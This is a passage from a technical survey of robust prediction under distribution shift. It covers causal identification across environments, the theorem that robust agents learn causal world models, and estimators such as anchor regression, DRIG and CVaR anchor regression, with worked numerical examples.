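If the causal slope is 1, a hidden factor pushes the input and the response in the same direction, and least squares overestimates the effect of $X$. If the slope is 2, the hidden factor pushes them in opposite directions, and least squares underestimates the effect. If the slope is 1.5, there is no confounding.

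The risks follow from a short calculation. A shift $A$ changes the error of a predictor with slope $b$ by $(\beta - b)A$. Since $A$ is independent of the noise, a shift with $\mathbb{E}[A^2] = a$ adds $a(\beta - b)^2$ to the training risk:

$$R(b) = \underbrace{1.5 + 2(b - 1.5)^2}_{\text{training risk}} + \; a(\beta - b)^2.$$

The training risk is the same in all three models because they produce the same data. Only the last term depends on which model is true.

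At $a = 18$, the average of a predictor's risks under $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ is $6 + 20(b - 1.5)^2$. The larger of the two risks is therefore at least 6 for every $b$, and it equals 6 only at the least-squares slope of 1.5. If the shift is normal, no function, linear or curved, has an average risk below 6 over these two models. Someone who knew the true model could achieve a risk of 1.95, so every predictor is at least 4.05 above the attainable minimum in at least one of the models. The definition fails for every tolerance below 4.05.

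More patients from the same hospital would sharpen the estimates of 2, 3 and 6, but would not help choose between the three models, because all three give those same values. The table also understates the possible risk, because its causal slopes go no lower than 1 and no higher than 2. If slopes of 0 and 3 are possible too, the worst-case risk of least squares at $m = 18$ is 42, and if the causal slope has no limit, no predictor has a finite guarantee. Kostin and colleagues face the same problem in their general linear model, and avoid it by assuming a known bound on the size of the causal coefficients.

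Knowledge from outside the data can shrink the set of candidate models. If clinicians are sure that the hidden factor pushes $X$ and $Y$ in the same direction and that the causal slope is at least 1, then the causal slope lies between 1 and 1.5. Predicting with a slope of 1.25 then has a worst-case risk of 2.75, less than half that of least squares. Non-normal noise can also separate models that are indistinguishable under normal noise, as Christiansen and colleagues note, but this too relies on an assumption about how the data arose.

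### What a second environment adds

Now suppose that the analyst also has data from an environment where $A$ varies, with mean 0 and variance 2, and that the true causal slope is 1. The variance of $X$ rises from 2 to 4 and the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ rises from 3 to 5. In both environments

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \beta \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Cov}(n,u).$$

The unknown covariance of the noise terms is the same in both, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one equation from the other:

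$$\beta = \frac{5 - 3}{4 - 2} = 1.$$

The models with causal slopes of 1.5 and 2 would have produced covariances of 6 and 7 in the second environment, so the new data rule them out. Given $\beta = 1$, the equations from the first environment give $\operatorname{Cov}(n,u) = 1$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u) = 2$. The analyst can then compute the minimax slope for any $m$. For example, the slope is 1.05 for $m = 18$, a shift nine times as large as any in the training data.

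The analyst needs to know which environment each patient came from. Least squares on a pooled file with equal numbers from each environment gives a slope of $4/3$, whose worst-case risk at $m = 18$ is about 3.6, which is better than 6 but far from 1.95. The variances and covariance in the pooled file are also, again, consistent with every causal slope.

A difference in means also works. If the second hospital gives every patient one more unit of a drug, the average outcome changes by exactly $\beta$.

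All this depends on the second environment changing only $A$. Suppose that in the vasopressor example the hidden confounder, severity, shifts instead. The second hospital doses in the same way as the first but has sicker patients, with average severity 1 instead of 0. Average dose rises by 1 and the average score by $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$. The analyst concludes that each unit of the drug makes the score worse by 1.5 points, when it really improves it by half a point. Even ordinary least squares, with its slope of $+0.5$, was closer. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the two hospitals' data, because a model with a causal slope of 1.5 fits them perfectly. A third hospital that dosed differently would give a conflicting estimate and so warn the analyst, but a third that also differed only in severity would give the same wrong estimate.

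### Several inputs and the rank condition

With $d$ inputs, $\beta$ is a vector of causal coefficients, and $A$ and $n$ are vectors too. The same subtraction, with environment 0 as the unshifted reference, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_e[XY] - \mathbb{E}_0[XY] = S_e\,\beta, \qquad S_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top] - \mathbb{E}_0[XX^\top] = \mathbb{E}\big[A_e A_e^\top\big].$$

The analyst can estimate everything in the equations except $\beta$. The equations determine $\beta$ uniquely if the sum of the matrices $S_e$ over the training environments is invertible. Otherwise, they determine it only along the directions in which the environments differ.

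Suppose one hospital gives higher doses of two drugs than another, with both doses increased by the same amount. Comparing the hospitals shows the combined effect of one extra unit of each drug, $\beta_1 + \beta_2$, but not how much each drug contributes. Because the doses change together, the data contain only one shift direction. To separate the coefficients, the analyst needs a hospital that changes the doses in a different proportion.

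Economists reached this condition through *instrumental variables*. An instrument is an observed variable that affects the inputs, is independent of the response noise and affects $Y$ only through the inputs. The environment label can be an instrument if it meets these requirements. Since the instrument $A$ is uncorrelated with $Y - \beta^\top X$, the coefficients satisfy $\mathbb{E}[AY] = \mathbb{E}[AX^\top]\beta$. This system has a unique solution if and only if $\mathbb{E}[AX^\top]$ has rank $d$, which requires at least $d$ instruments.

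The number of environments needed depends on how they differ. If each environment shifts only the means of the inputs, it contributes one direction, so 20 inputs need at least 20 shifted environments besides the reference. A single environment that changes the variances of all the inputs independently of one another contributes every direction. Kostin and colleagues prove that the training data identify the causal coefficients only along the directions of these mean and variance shifts. They also describe all the models that remain possible, and in the one-input example with $A = 0$ their formula reduces to the two equations above. When the rank condition fails, finding what a predictor can still achieve is a problem of *partial identification*.

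### When knowing the causal function is enough

Even if the training environments identify the causal function from $X$ to $Y$, a shifted distribution still depends on how the hidden confounder affects $X$ after the intervention.

Christiansen and colleagues start from a simple sufficient condition (their Proposition 4.1). Generalisation is possible if all the models that fit the training distribution also agree on the distribution of $(X,Y)$ under every intervention in the class. Each predictor then has the same worst-case risk in all of those models, so the analyst can solve the minimax problem with any one of them.

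Proposition 4.2 gives a case where generalisation fails even though the causal function is known. The model is

$$H := \sigma\varepsilon_H, \quad X := \gamma A + \varepsilon_X + H/\sigma, \quad Y := \beta X + \varepsilon_Y + H/\sigma,$$

where $A$ is an observed instrument. When $\gamma$ is not zero, $A$ identifies $\beta$. But $H$ enters both equations only as $H/\sigma$, which equals $\varepsilon_H$ whatever $\sigma$ is, so the training data contain no information about the scale of $H$. Now let the intervention set $X := H$. In a hospital, this would be a policy of dosing in direct proportion to some aspect of severity that the old records never measured.

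Let all the noise terms have variance 1. The best slope after the intervention is $\beta + 1/\sigma$, with risk 1, but $\sigma$ can't be determined from the data. If an analyst guesses $\sigma = 1$ and uses the slope $\beta + 1$ when $\sigma$ is really 10, the risk is 82. Every slope other than $\beta$ can have arbitrarily large risk, depending on $\sigma$. The causal slope $\beta$ has risk 2 for every $\sigma$, which is always 1 more than the minimum. No single predictor comes close to the minimum in all the models, so the definition is not met.

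To exclude such cases, Christiansen and colleagues restrict how the hidden confounder $H$ may act on $X$ after an intervention. In their full model, $X := g(A) + h_2(H, \varepsilon_X)$, where the instrument $A$ acts through $g$. They call an intervention *confounding-preserving* if the new equation for $X$ uses $H$ only through the original term $h_2(H, \varepsilon_X)$. The new equation may also use $A$, $g(A)$ and fresh independent noise.

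If a new hospital gives dose $x + 2$ or $2x$ to patients who would otherwise have received $x$, the intervention preserves the confounding. If $h_2(H, \varepsilon_X) = H + \varepsilon_X$ and doctors in the new hospital respond twice as strongly to severity $H$ but as before to everything else, the new equation contains $2H + \varepsilon_X$. This is not a function of $H + \varepsilon_X$, so the intervention is neither confounding-preserving nor confounding-removing. Such an intervention is plausible, because doctors do differ in how they respond to severe illness.

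Proposition 4.3 is the positive result. Generalisation is possible under three conditions:

- The training distribution identifies the causal function on the range of inputs that occur in training.
- The interventions do not take the inputs outside that range.
- Either all the interventions preserve the confounding, or at least one of them removes it.

If all the interventions preserve the confounding, the analyst can simulate the shifted environments. In the one-input example, once the causal slope is known to be 1, the analyst computes $u = Y - X$ for each training patient and keeps it paired with that patient's $n$. The analyst then adds a simulated shift to $n$ and calculates the new $X$ and $Y$. Because keeping the pairs $(n, u)$ together preserves the confounding, the simulated data have the right distribution, and Proposition 4.1 applies.

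If one intervention in the class removes the confounding, the causal function is minimax. The analyst already has that function, so simulation is not needed. It may also be impossible, because other interventions in the class can depend on $H$ in unknown ways. Proposition 4.1 therefore does not give a necessary condition.

Inputs outside the training range call for a further assumption about how the function continues there, which linearity supplies.

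### When the causal function can stay unknown

The causal function is also more than the analyst needs in some cases. With several inputs, let $M$ be a matrix that bounds the test shifts, so that $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$ can be at most $M$. The worst-case risk of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$ is then

$$\text{(risk in the unshifted environment)} \; + \; (\beta - b)^\top M\, (\beta - b).$$

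The analyst can estimate the unshifted risk directly. The other term depends on $\beta$ only along the directions in which the test shifts move the inputs. If the training environments differ along those directions, the analyst can compute the whole expression for every $b$ and minimise it, even without knowing $\beta$ in other directions.

In the two-drug example, suppose future hospitals will also raise or lower both doses together. The shift term is then proportional to $(\beta_1 + \beta_2 - b_1 - b_2)^2$. The training data identify $\beta_1 + \beta_2$, so they identify the minimax predictor, even though they don't rule out that one of the drugs has no effect. More generally, Kostin and colleagues prove that, in their model, the training data identify the robust predictor whenever the test shifts stay within the directions of the training shifts. If nothing shifts, $M = 0$ and the minimax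 predictor is least squares, which requires no causal knowledge.

The same holds for mixtures of known hospitals, the shift set used in group DRO. Christiansen and colleagues remark that generalisation does not require the causal function to be identified if the environment is a category and the test data contain only categories seen in training. The analyst has data from each hospital, so they can measure a predictor's risk in each one.

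So the training data need to vary in the directions that matter at test time, which can be far fewer than $d$. The full rank condition is needed only if the shift could be in any direction.

### Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any system that adapts well to many shifts must have learned the causal structure of its environment, whatever its architecture or training method.

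An agent observes some variables and makes a decision, then receives a utility that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. In prediction, the decision is the prediction and the utility is minus the loss. The agent's *regret* is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible expected utility. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding a constant to it. The shifts also include random mixtures of these, such as making change 1 with probability 0.3 and change 2 otherwise.

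Their main theorem is that if an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. This holds for almost all decision problems that meet the assumptions. The model covers the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never observes. It is exact at $\delta = 0$, and the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. When $\delta > 0$, the model may also miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an approximate causal model is sufficient for low regret.

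The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example where the agent in effect gains by matching its decision to a binary variable $Y$. The outsider wants to know the probability $p$ that $Y = 0$ when an intervention sets another variable $X$ to 0. A mixture of interventions sets $X = 0$ with probability $q$ and otherwise forces $Y = 1$. Under this mixture, $Y = 0$ has probability $pq$, so the best decision switches from 1 to 0 when $pq$ passes one half. If the outsider sees the switch at $q = 5/7$, then $p = 0.7$. Repeating this with $X$ set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1, and since the two probabilities differ, $X$ must be a cause of $Y$.

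The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the environment variables that affect its utility (an *unmediated* task).
- The best policy depends on the environment's distribution, so that shifts matter (*domain dependence*).
- Every variable takes finitely many values, and the outsider knows the utility function.
- The agent has low regret under local interventions on *all* the environment variables. Those include the response and the hidden confounders, which the other results in this section leave alone.

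The agent also receives a description of the shift as input. Richens and Everitt defend this by arguing that adapting to known shifts is easier, since an agent that does well without the description could ignore it. They conclude that any knowledge needed to adapt to known shifts is also needed for unknown ones.

### What this implies for a fixed predictor

A fixed predictor, which applies one function $f(x)$ in every environment, is formally an agent that ignores the description of the shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that, under domain dependence, no single policy is optimal across all the shifts. A fixed predictor therefore can't have zero regret everywhere, and in general it can't have very small regret either. Since the theorem assumes low regret, it implies nothing about what such a predictor has learned. When one policy is optimal under every shift, as with a flexible predictor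 under pure covariate shift, the agent is robust without any causal model.

Minimax predictors minimise worst-case risk, so they need not have low regret in every environment. In the one-input example with $m = 18$ and a causal slope of 1, the minimax slope of 1.05 has a risk of 1.905 when nothing shifts, compared with 1.5 for least squares. The minimax slope alone also does not determine the causal slope, since a slope of 1.25 is minimax both for a causal slope of 1 at $m = 2$ and for a causal slope of $11/9$ at $m = 18$.

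By contrast, the causal slope can be worked out from the answers of an agent that receives $m$ and adjusts to it. If the agent answers 1.5 for $m = 0$ and 1.25 for $m = 2$, and the variance of $X$ in training is 2, the causal slope must be 1. In this small case, the slope follows from how the answer varies with the shift, which is the kind of information that Richens and Everitt use.

Richens and Everitt's theorem does constrain learning procedures. If a procedure uses the training data, plus whatever data exist from each target environment, to return a low-regret predictor for each of those environments, then the data it used must be enough to identify the causal model. In their example, the response causes the feature used to predict it. The joint distribution of the two does not in general determine which causes which, so no procedure can guarantee adaptation to shifts in both from that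 distribution alone. Unlabelled features from the target environments could in principle identify the causal direction, since an intervention on the response would change the distribution of the feature.

### Replies and extensions

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, praises the result but objects that real agents have to work out what has changed from their own observations, whereas the agent in the proof receives the intervention directly. The post also calls the phrase "world model" misleading, because an outsider could reconstruct a causal model by questioning an agent even if the agent did not use one internally. Similarly, one can derive a utility function from a person's consistent bets without supposing that the person computes with it. This second objection does not dispute the proof that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent"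 to a causal model. But the proof does not support Richens and Everitt's conclusion that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, if that means the agent represents one internally.

The assumption of an unmediated task has drawn the most follow-up work. Ceriscioli (2026) argues in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that it restricts the result to a very limited set of decision tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove the assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and apply their results to sequential decisions with partial observation. The assumption usually holds for supervised prediction, but it fails when, for example, a sepsis score prompts doctors to treat a patient and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

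*General agents contain world models* (2025) studies a different kind of generalisation, in which agents must reach new goals in an unchanged environment. According to Richens and Everitt, distribution shift is more demanding, because the optimal policies for all shifts under one utility already determine the optimal policies for other utilities. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the objection about the agent's inputs. It removes the explicit task or environment label, so the agent sees only its own history and must hold any knowledge of the environment in its memory.

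## Learning a robust predictor from several environments

The previous section showed that, in a linear model with additive shifts, an analyst can find the minimax predictor if the training environments vary in the same directions as future shifts. The estimators below do this by adding a penalty to least squares for the part of the error that changes between environments. They differ in which changes they can detect and in what they assume about how the data were generated.

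### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, needs one extra piece of information in the training data, the *anchor variable* $A$. An anchor is an observed variable that shifts the others and that none of them affects, such as the hospital, the date or the batch of an experiment. The analyst needs it for training but not for prediction. The model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} = B \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA,$$

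where the matrix $B$ contains the effects of the variables on one another, $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of $A$, and the matrix $M$ describes how the anchor shifts each variable. An instrument may affect $Y$ only through the inputs, but an anchor may also act directly on $Y$ and on the hidden confounder $H$. The hospital can therefore serve as an anchor even if some hospitals admit sicker patients.

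For candidate coefficients $b$, let $r = Y - b^\top X$ be the residual. Its projection on the anchor, $P_A r$, is the best linear prediction of $r$ from $A$. If $A$ is the hospital label, $P_A r$ is the average residual at the patient's hospital, and $r - P_A r$ is the patient's deviation from that average. Anchor regression gives the two parts different weights:

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

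All variables have mean zero here, so in practice the analyst first subtracts the overall averages. With hospital labels, the objective is the average variance of the residuals within hospitals plus $\gamma$ times the average across hospitals of the squared mean residual. The second term penalises a predictor whose errors are systematically high at one hospital and low at another.

Ordinary least-squares software can do the computation. The analyst multiplies the part of each variable that the anchor predicts by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs least squares on the result. For example, suppose $\gamma = 4$ and a hospital's average dose is 1 unit above the overall mean. A patient there whose dose is 1.5 units above the overall mean gets the new value $0.5 + 2 \times 1 = 2.5$. The outcomes change in the same way, so the differences between hospital averages double.

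Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid under confounding. If there are more inputs than cases, the analyst can add a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. With hospital labels, normal noise and some technical conditions, the fitted model's worst-case risk then exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

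$$\frac{s\,(\log d + \log k)}{n_{\min}},$$

where $s$ is the number of non-zero coefficients, $d$ the number of inputs, $k$ the number of hospitals and $n_{\min}$ the number of patients in the smallest hospital. The usual lasso bound has the total number of patients in the denominator, so a single very small hospital weakens the guarantee.

At $\gamma = 0$, the method uses only the variation within hospitals, which is the "correction for site" described earlier. At $\gamma = 1$, it weights the two parts equally, which is least squares on the pooled data. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it approaches two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variables estimator, which predicts the inputs from $A$ and then regresses $Y$ on those predictions. If $A$ is a valid instrument and there are enough instruments, two-stage least squares gives the causal coefficients.

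The earlier example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, in which $A$ marks two hospitals, illustrates the whole range of $\gamma$. There $X := A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, and minimising the objective gives the slope $1 + 2/(2+\gamma)$. The last column of the table gives the risk at a new hospital where $X$ is shifted up by 1.8 units, compared with shifts of 1 unit in training.

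| $\gamma$ | Equivalent method | Slope | Largest shift of $X$ it is minimax for | Risk at a shift of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correction for site | 2 | 0 | 6.24 |
| 1 | Least squares | 1.67 | 1 | 4.66 |
| 5 | None | 1.29 | 2.24 | 4.28 |
| $\infty$ | Two-stage least squares | 1 | Unlimited | 5 |

The lowest possible risk at this shift is 4.24, so planning for a somewhat larger shift than the real one costs little.

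### Why the penalty is a worst-case risk

The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is that, for every $b$, the anchor objective equals the largest risk over a set of shifts. A shift $v$ takes the place of $MA$ in the model, and the set contains every $v$ with

$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma S, \qquad S = M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that in every direction, the squared size of the test shift is at most $\gamma$ times the mean squared size of the training shifts. Test shifts can therefore be up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as typical training shifts in the same directions.

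The proof takes only a few steps. Solving the model's equations gives $(X, Y, H) = (I - B)^{-1}(\varepsilon + MA)$, so every variable is a linear combination of the noise and the anchor's shifts. The residual is too, which means that some vector $w$, depending on $b$ and $B$, satisfies

$$r = w^\top \varepsilon + w^\top M A.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $A$, the projection $P_A r$ is $w^\top M A$ and the remainder is $w^\top \varepsilon$. The anchor objective is therefore $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + \gamma\, w^\top S w$.

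In a shifted environment the residual is $w^\top\varepsilon + w^\top v$, and the risk is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2$. The condition on $v$ gives $(w^\top v)^2 \le \gamma\, w^\top S w$. The shift $v = \sqrt{\gamma}\, S w / \sqrt{w^\top S w}$ is in the set and reaches this bound, so the largest risk equals the anchor objective.

The analyst doesn't need to know $w$, $B$ or $M$, because both terms are averages that can be computed from $X$, $Y$ and $A$. The projection measures how much the anchor's shifts change the error, whichever equations the shifts pass through. Two models with different causal coefficients can therefore imply the same risk under every shift of this kind.

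Suppose, for instance, that two hospitals in the vasopressor example dose in the same way but have average severities of $-1$ and $+1$. A similar pair led the analyst in the previous section to conclude wrongly that each unit of the drug makes the score 1.5 points worse. With the hospital as the anchor, the slope is $(1 + 1.5\gamma)/(2 + \gamma)$. It is 0.83 for least squares and 1.17 at $\gamma = 4$, and it approaches 1.5 as $\gamma$ grows. These are all wrong estimates of the drug's effect, which is $-0.5$. But at a new hospital with average severity 2, the slope for $\gamma = 4$ has risk 4.33, compared with 5 for least squares and 21 for the causal slope. This protection doesn't extend to a hospital that doses differently, because the training hospitals all dosed in the same way.

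Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove that if $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \to \infty$ give the same coefficients, every $\gamma$ in between does too. Under a further condition that can be checked from the data, the risk then stays the same for shifts of any size in the anchor's directions, so the analyst can use least squares. If, in addition, the anchor affects every input, the causal graph has no cycles and no effects cancel by coincidence, then the coefficients are causal effects and there is no hidden confounding.

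### K-class estimators, PULSE and noisy anchors

Economists have used *K-class estimators*, which Theil and Nagar studied, since the 1950s to estimate causal effects from instruments. These estimators have a parameter $\kappa$ that is 0 for least squares and 1 for two-stage least squares. Martin Emil Jakobsen pointed out to Rothenhäusler and colleagues that anchor regression gives the same family, with $\gamma = 1/(1-\kappa)$. The theorem therefore also justifies K-class estimators as minimax predictors for shifts of bounded size.

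Jakobsen and Peters later used this link to build PULSE, an estimator for valid instruments that sets $\kappa$ from the data. It tests whether the residuals are uncorrelated with the instruments, then picks the coefficients with the lowest training error among those the test does not reject. This $\kappa$ depends on how precisely the data determine the causal effect, not on how large future shifts will be.

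Often the analyst can't record the anchor and has only a noisy measurement of it, which weakens the protection. Consider the one-input example ($X = A + n$, $Y = X + u$, causal slope 1) in the environment where $A$ has variance 2. If the analyst records $A$, anchor regression with $\gamma = 9$ gives the slope 1.05, which is minimax for shifts with $\mathbb{E}[A^2]$ up to 18. If the analyst records only $W = A + e$, where $e$ is an independent error that also has variance 2, the projection on $W$ picks up half of the squared error that the shift causes, and $\gamma = 9$ protects only up to $\mathbb{E}[A^2] = 10$. The analyst can't work out the noise level from a single noisy measurement of $A$, and so can't tell whether the limit is 18 or 10.

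Oberst and colleagues studied linear prediction with such proxies and found that a second proxy solves the problem. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ both measure $A$ with independent errors, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[rW_1]\,\mathbb{E}[rW_2]}{\mathbb{E}[W_1W_2]}$$

equals the penalty that the true anchor would give, because the errors drop out of all three averages.

### Using changes in variance: DRIG

The anchor regression penalty with environment labels depends only on differences in means. In the one-input example, $A$ is 0 in the first environment and has mean 0 and variance 2 in the second. The average residual is zero in both environments for every slope, so the penalty is always zero. Anchor regression therefore gives the pooled least-squares slope of 4/3 for every $\gamma$, even though the difference in variances is enough to identify the causal slope.

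Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that uses this information, called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). It compares whole risks instead of average residuals. Let environment 0 be the reference and let $\omega_e$ be weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimises

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big),$$

the risk in the reference environment plus $\gamma$ times the weighted excess risk of the others.

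The method assumes that the reference environment is the least disturbed, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^0\varepsilon^{0\top}] \preceq \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$ for every environment $e$, where $\varepsilon^e$ is everything that enters the equations from outside, including noise, hidden confounding and interventions. This ensures that no excess risk is negative, whatever $b$ is. Untreated cells in a laboratory experiment are a natural candidate for the reference. Because the causal effects are the same in every environment, the assumption is equivalent to the same ordering of the second moments of $(X, Y)$, which the analyst can check. Shen and colleagues give a weaker version, in which a group of mildly disturbed environments replaces the single reference.

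The proof for anchor regression also works here. The residual is again $w^\top\varepsilon^e$, so each risk is $w^\top\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]w$. The DRIG objective is therefore the largest risk over test environments where the second moments of $\varepsilon$ are at most those of the reference plus $\gamma$ times the average excess of the training environments over the reference. The interventions may also act on $Y$ and on hidden variables.

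This is enough to finish the one-input example. With $d = b - 1$, the reference risk is $2d^2 - 2d + 2$ and the excess risk of the second environment is $2d^2$. If all the weight is on the second environment and $\gamma = 9$, DRIG minimises

$$2d^2 - 2d + 2 + 9 \times 2d^2 = 20d^2 - 2d + 2.$$

The minimum is at $d = 0.05$, so the slope is 1.05 and its worst-case risk for shifts up to $m = 18$ is 1.95. With only one environment, finding these values required knowing the causal slope. Least squares fitted to the reference environment has a worst-case risk of 6.

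At $\gamma = 0$, DRIG is least squares on the reference environment alone. At $\gamma = 1$, it is least squares on all the environments, using their weights. With two environments and $\gamma \to \infty$, DRIG minimises only the excess risk, which is the same as subtracting one environment's moments from the other's, as in the previous section. In the limit, the average gradient of the environments' risks equals the gradient of the reference risk, which explains the method's name.

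Shen and colleagues prove that if any variances shift, DRIG protects against shifts in more directions than anchor regression does, and often in many more. If the environments differ only in their means, the two methods are the same.

$\gamma$ has different meanings in anchor regression and DRIG. In anchor regression, it multiplies the mean squared shift that the anchor explains, measured from the overall average. In DRIG, it multiplies the excess of the second moments, variances included, over the reference environment. At $\gamma = 0$, anchor regression uses the variation within every hospital, while DRIG uses only the reference hospital. In the one-input example with only labels recorded, $\gamma = 9$ gives 4/3 in anchor regression and 1.05 in DRIG. The scale of $\gamma$ in DRIG also depends on the weights, and with equal weights on the two environments, DRIG needs $\gamma = 18$ to reach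 1.05.

### Choosing the strength of protection

In principle, an analyst who expects shifts $k$ times as large as those in training should set $\gamma = k^2$ in anchor regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also interpret $\gamma$ without a structural model. If $(X, Y, A)$ is jointly normal, the anchor objective is a quantile, across values of the anchor, of the expected squared error, and $\gamma$ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For example, setting $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95% quantile, which the expected squared error exceeds for only 5% of anchor values.

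They advise against using this formula on real data, which are rarely normal, and recommend cross-validation instead. The analyst picks a quantile of the error, such as 90%, and holds out entire levels of the anchor, so that no hospital or day appears in both the fitting and test data. The analyst then chooses the $\gamma$ that minimises this quantile on the held-out levels. This approach requires future differences between environments to resemble past ones.

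They used anchor regression to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The data were 17,379 hourly counts from 2011 and 2012, and each day was a level of the anchor. They split the data into five consecutive blocks of time, trained on four and tested on the remaining one, rotating through all five. For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best $\gamma$ was about 2 and the error was 10% lower than with least squares. For the 5% quantile, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.35. Larger values of $\gamma$ helped on the worst days and slightly hurt on the easy ones, as expected from the theory. The 10% is probably optimistic, because they picked the best $\gamma$ on the same blocks they used to measure it.

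Shen and colleagues extend DRIG to set $\gamma$ using a small sample from the target environment, which can replace some of this guesswork. When many unlabelled cases and a few labelled ones are available, a further version replaces $\gamma$ with a matrix, so that the protection can be stronger in some directions than in others.

### Rare, large shifts

Anchor regression bases its shift set on the average squared shift in training. If most hospitals differ slightly in one respect and a few differ greatly in another, the average understates the rare differences. Raising $\gamma$ until the set covers them also enlarges the set in every other direction.

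Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, changes the penalty to address this. Let $\mu_e(b)$ be the mean residual in environment $e$, $\sigma_e^2(b)$ the variance of the residuals there, and $w_e$ the environment's share of the data. The method minimises

$$\sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big).$$

The conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the environments. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary anchor regression.

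The new objective is also exactly a worst-case risk. An average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ is the largest average that can be obtained by reweighting the environments, with no weight increased by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Each choice of weights defines a set of shifts, as in anchor regression, and the new shift set is the union of these sets. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the union is the smallest convex set that contains every training shift and its mirror image, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ it therefore contains every training shift.

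One of Londschien's examples has two inputs and hidden confounders $H_1$ and $H_2$, with $X = \delta + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = H_1 + H_2 + \varepsilon_Y$. In 90% of the data, the shift $\delta$ moves the first input by $\pm 1$. In the other 10%, it moves the second input by $\pm 3$. The mean squared shift is then 0.9 for both inputs, so anchor regression treats them alike and needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the rare shift. The common environments also have a noisier response, with noise variance 2 against 1 in the rare ones. Working through the equations gives these risks:

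| Method | Coefficients | Risk in common environments | Risk in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

CVaR anchor regression has lower risk than anchor regression in both kinds of environment, because it sharply reduces the second coefficient while preserving the first. Group DRO barely differs from least squares, because it gives more weight to the noisier common environments. CVaR anchor regression reweights only the mean residuals, so an environment doesn't get extra weight just for being noisy. For the same reason, its guarantee assumes average noise and doesn't bound the risk in an unusually noisy environment.

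The CVaR version is worse than plain anchor regression when the shifts follow a normal or other elliptical distribution. The two methods then produce the same predictors for suitable values of $\gamma$, but the CVaR version has more sampling error because it relies on fewer environments. In Londschien's three simulated examples, smaller values of $\alpha$ reliably reduced the risk once there were about 1,000 training cases. With fewer cases, they could increase the risk in one of the examples.

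In both methods, noise looks like a shift when environments are small, because the squared average residual of $n_e$ patients overstates the true squared mean by $\sigma_e^2/n_e$. If every hospital contributes ten patients, raising $\gamma$ indefinitely has no more effect than $\gamma = 10$ would have with exact averages. Londschien gives a correction, but it makes the objective non-convex and harder to minimise.

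As a test on real data, Londschien predicted the logarithm of the total fare for yellow taxi trips in New York. The training data were 6,033,360 trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Londschien fitted linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. For all three, lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average risk in the worst tenth of zones at a similar overall risk. Because the comparison matches models by their overall risk in April 2020, it shows that better compromises exist, but not whether someone with only the July data could have found them.

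### Two environments and no structural model

DRIG needs a reference environment that varies less than the others in every direction. Two hospitals may not meet this condition if one varies more in its use of the first drug and the other in its use of the second. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) extends the causal regularisation of Kania and Wit to any two environments with finite second moments.

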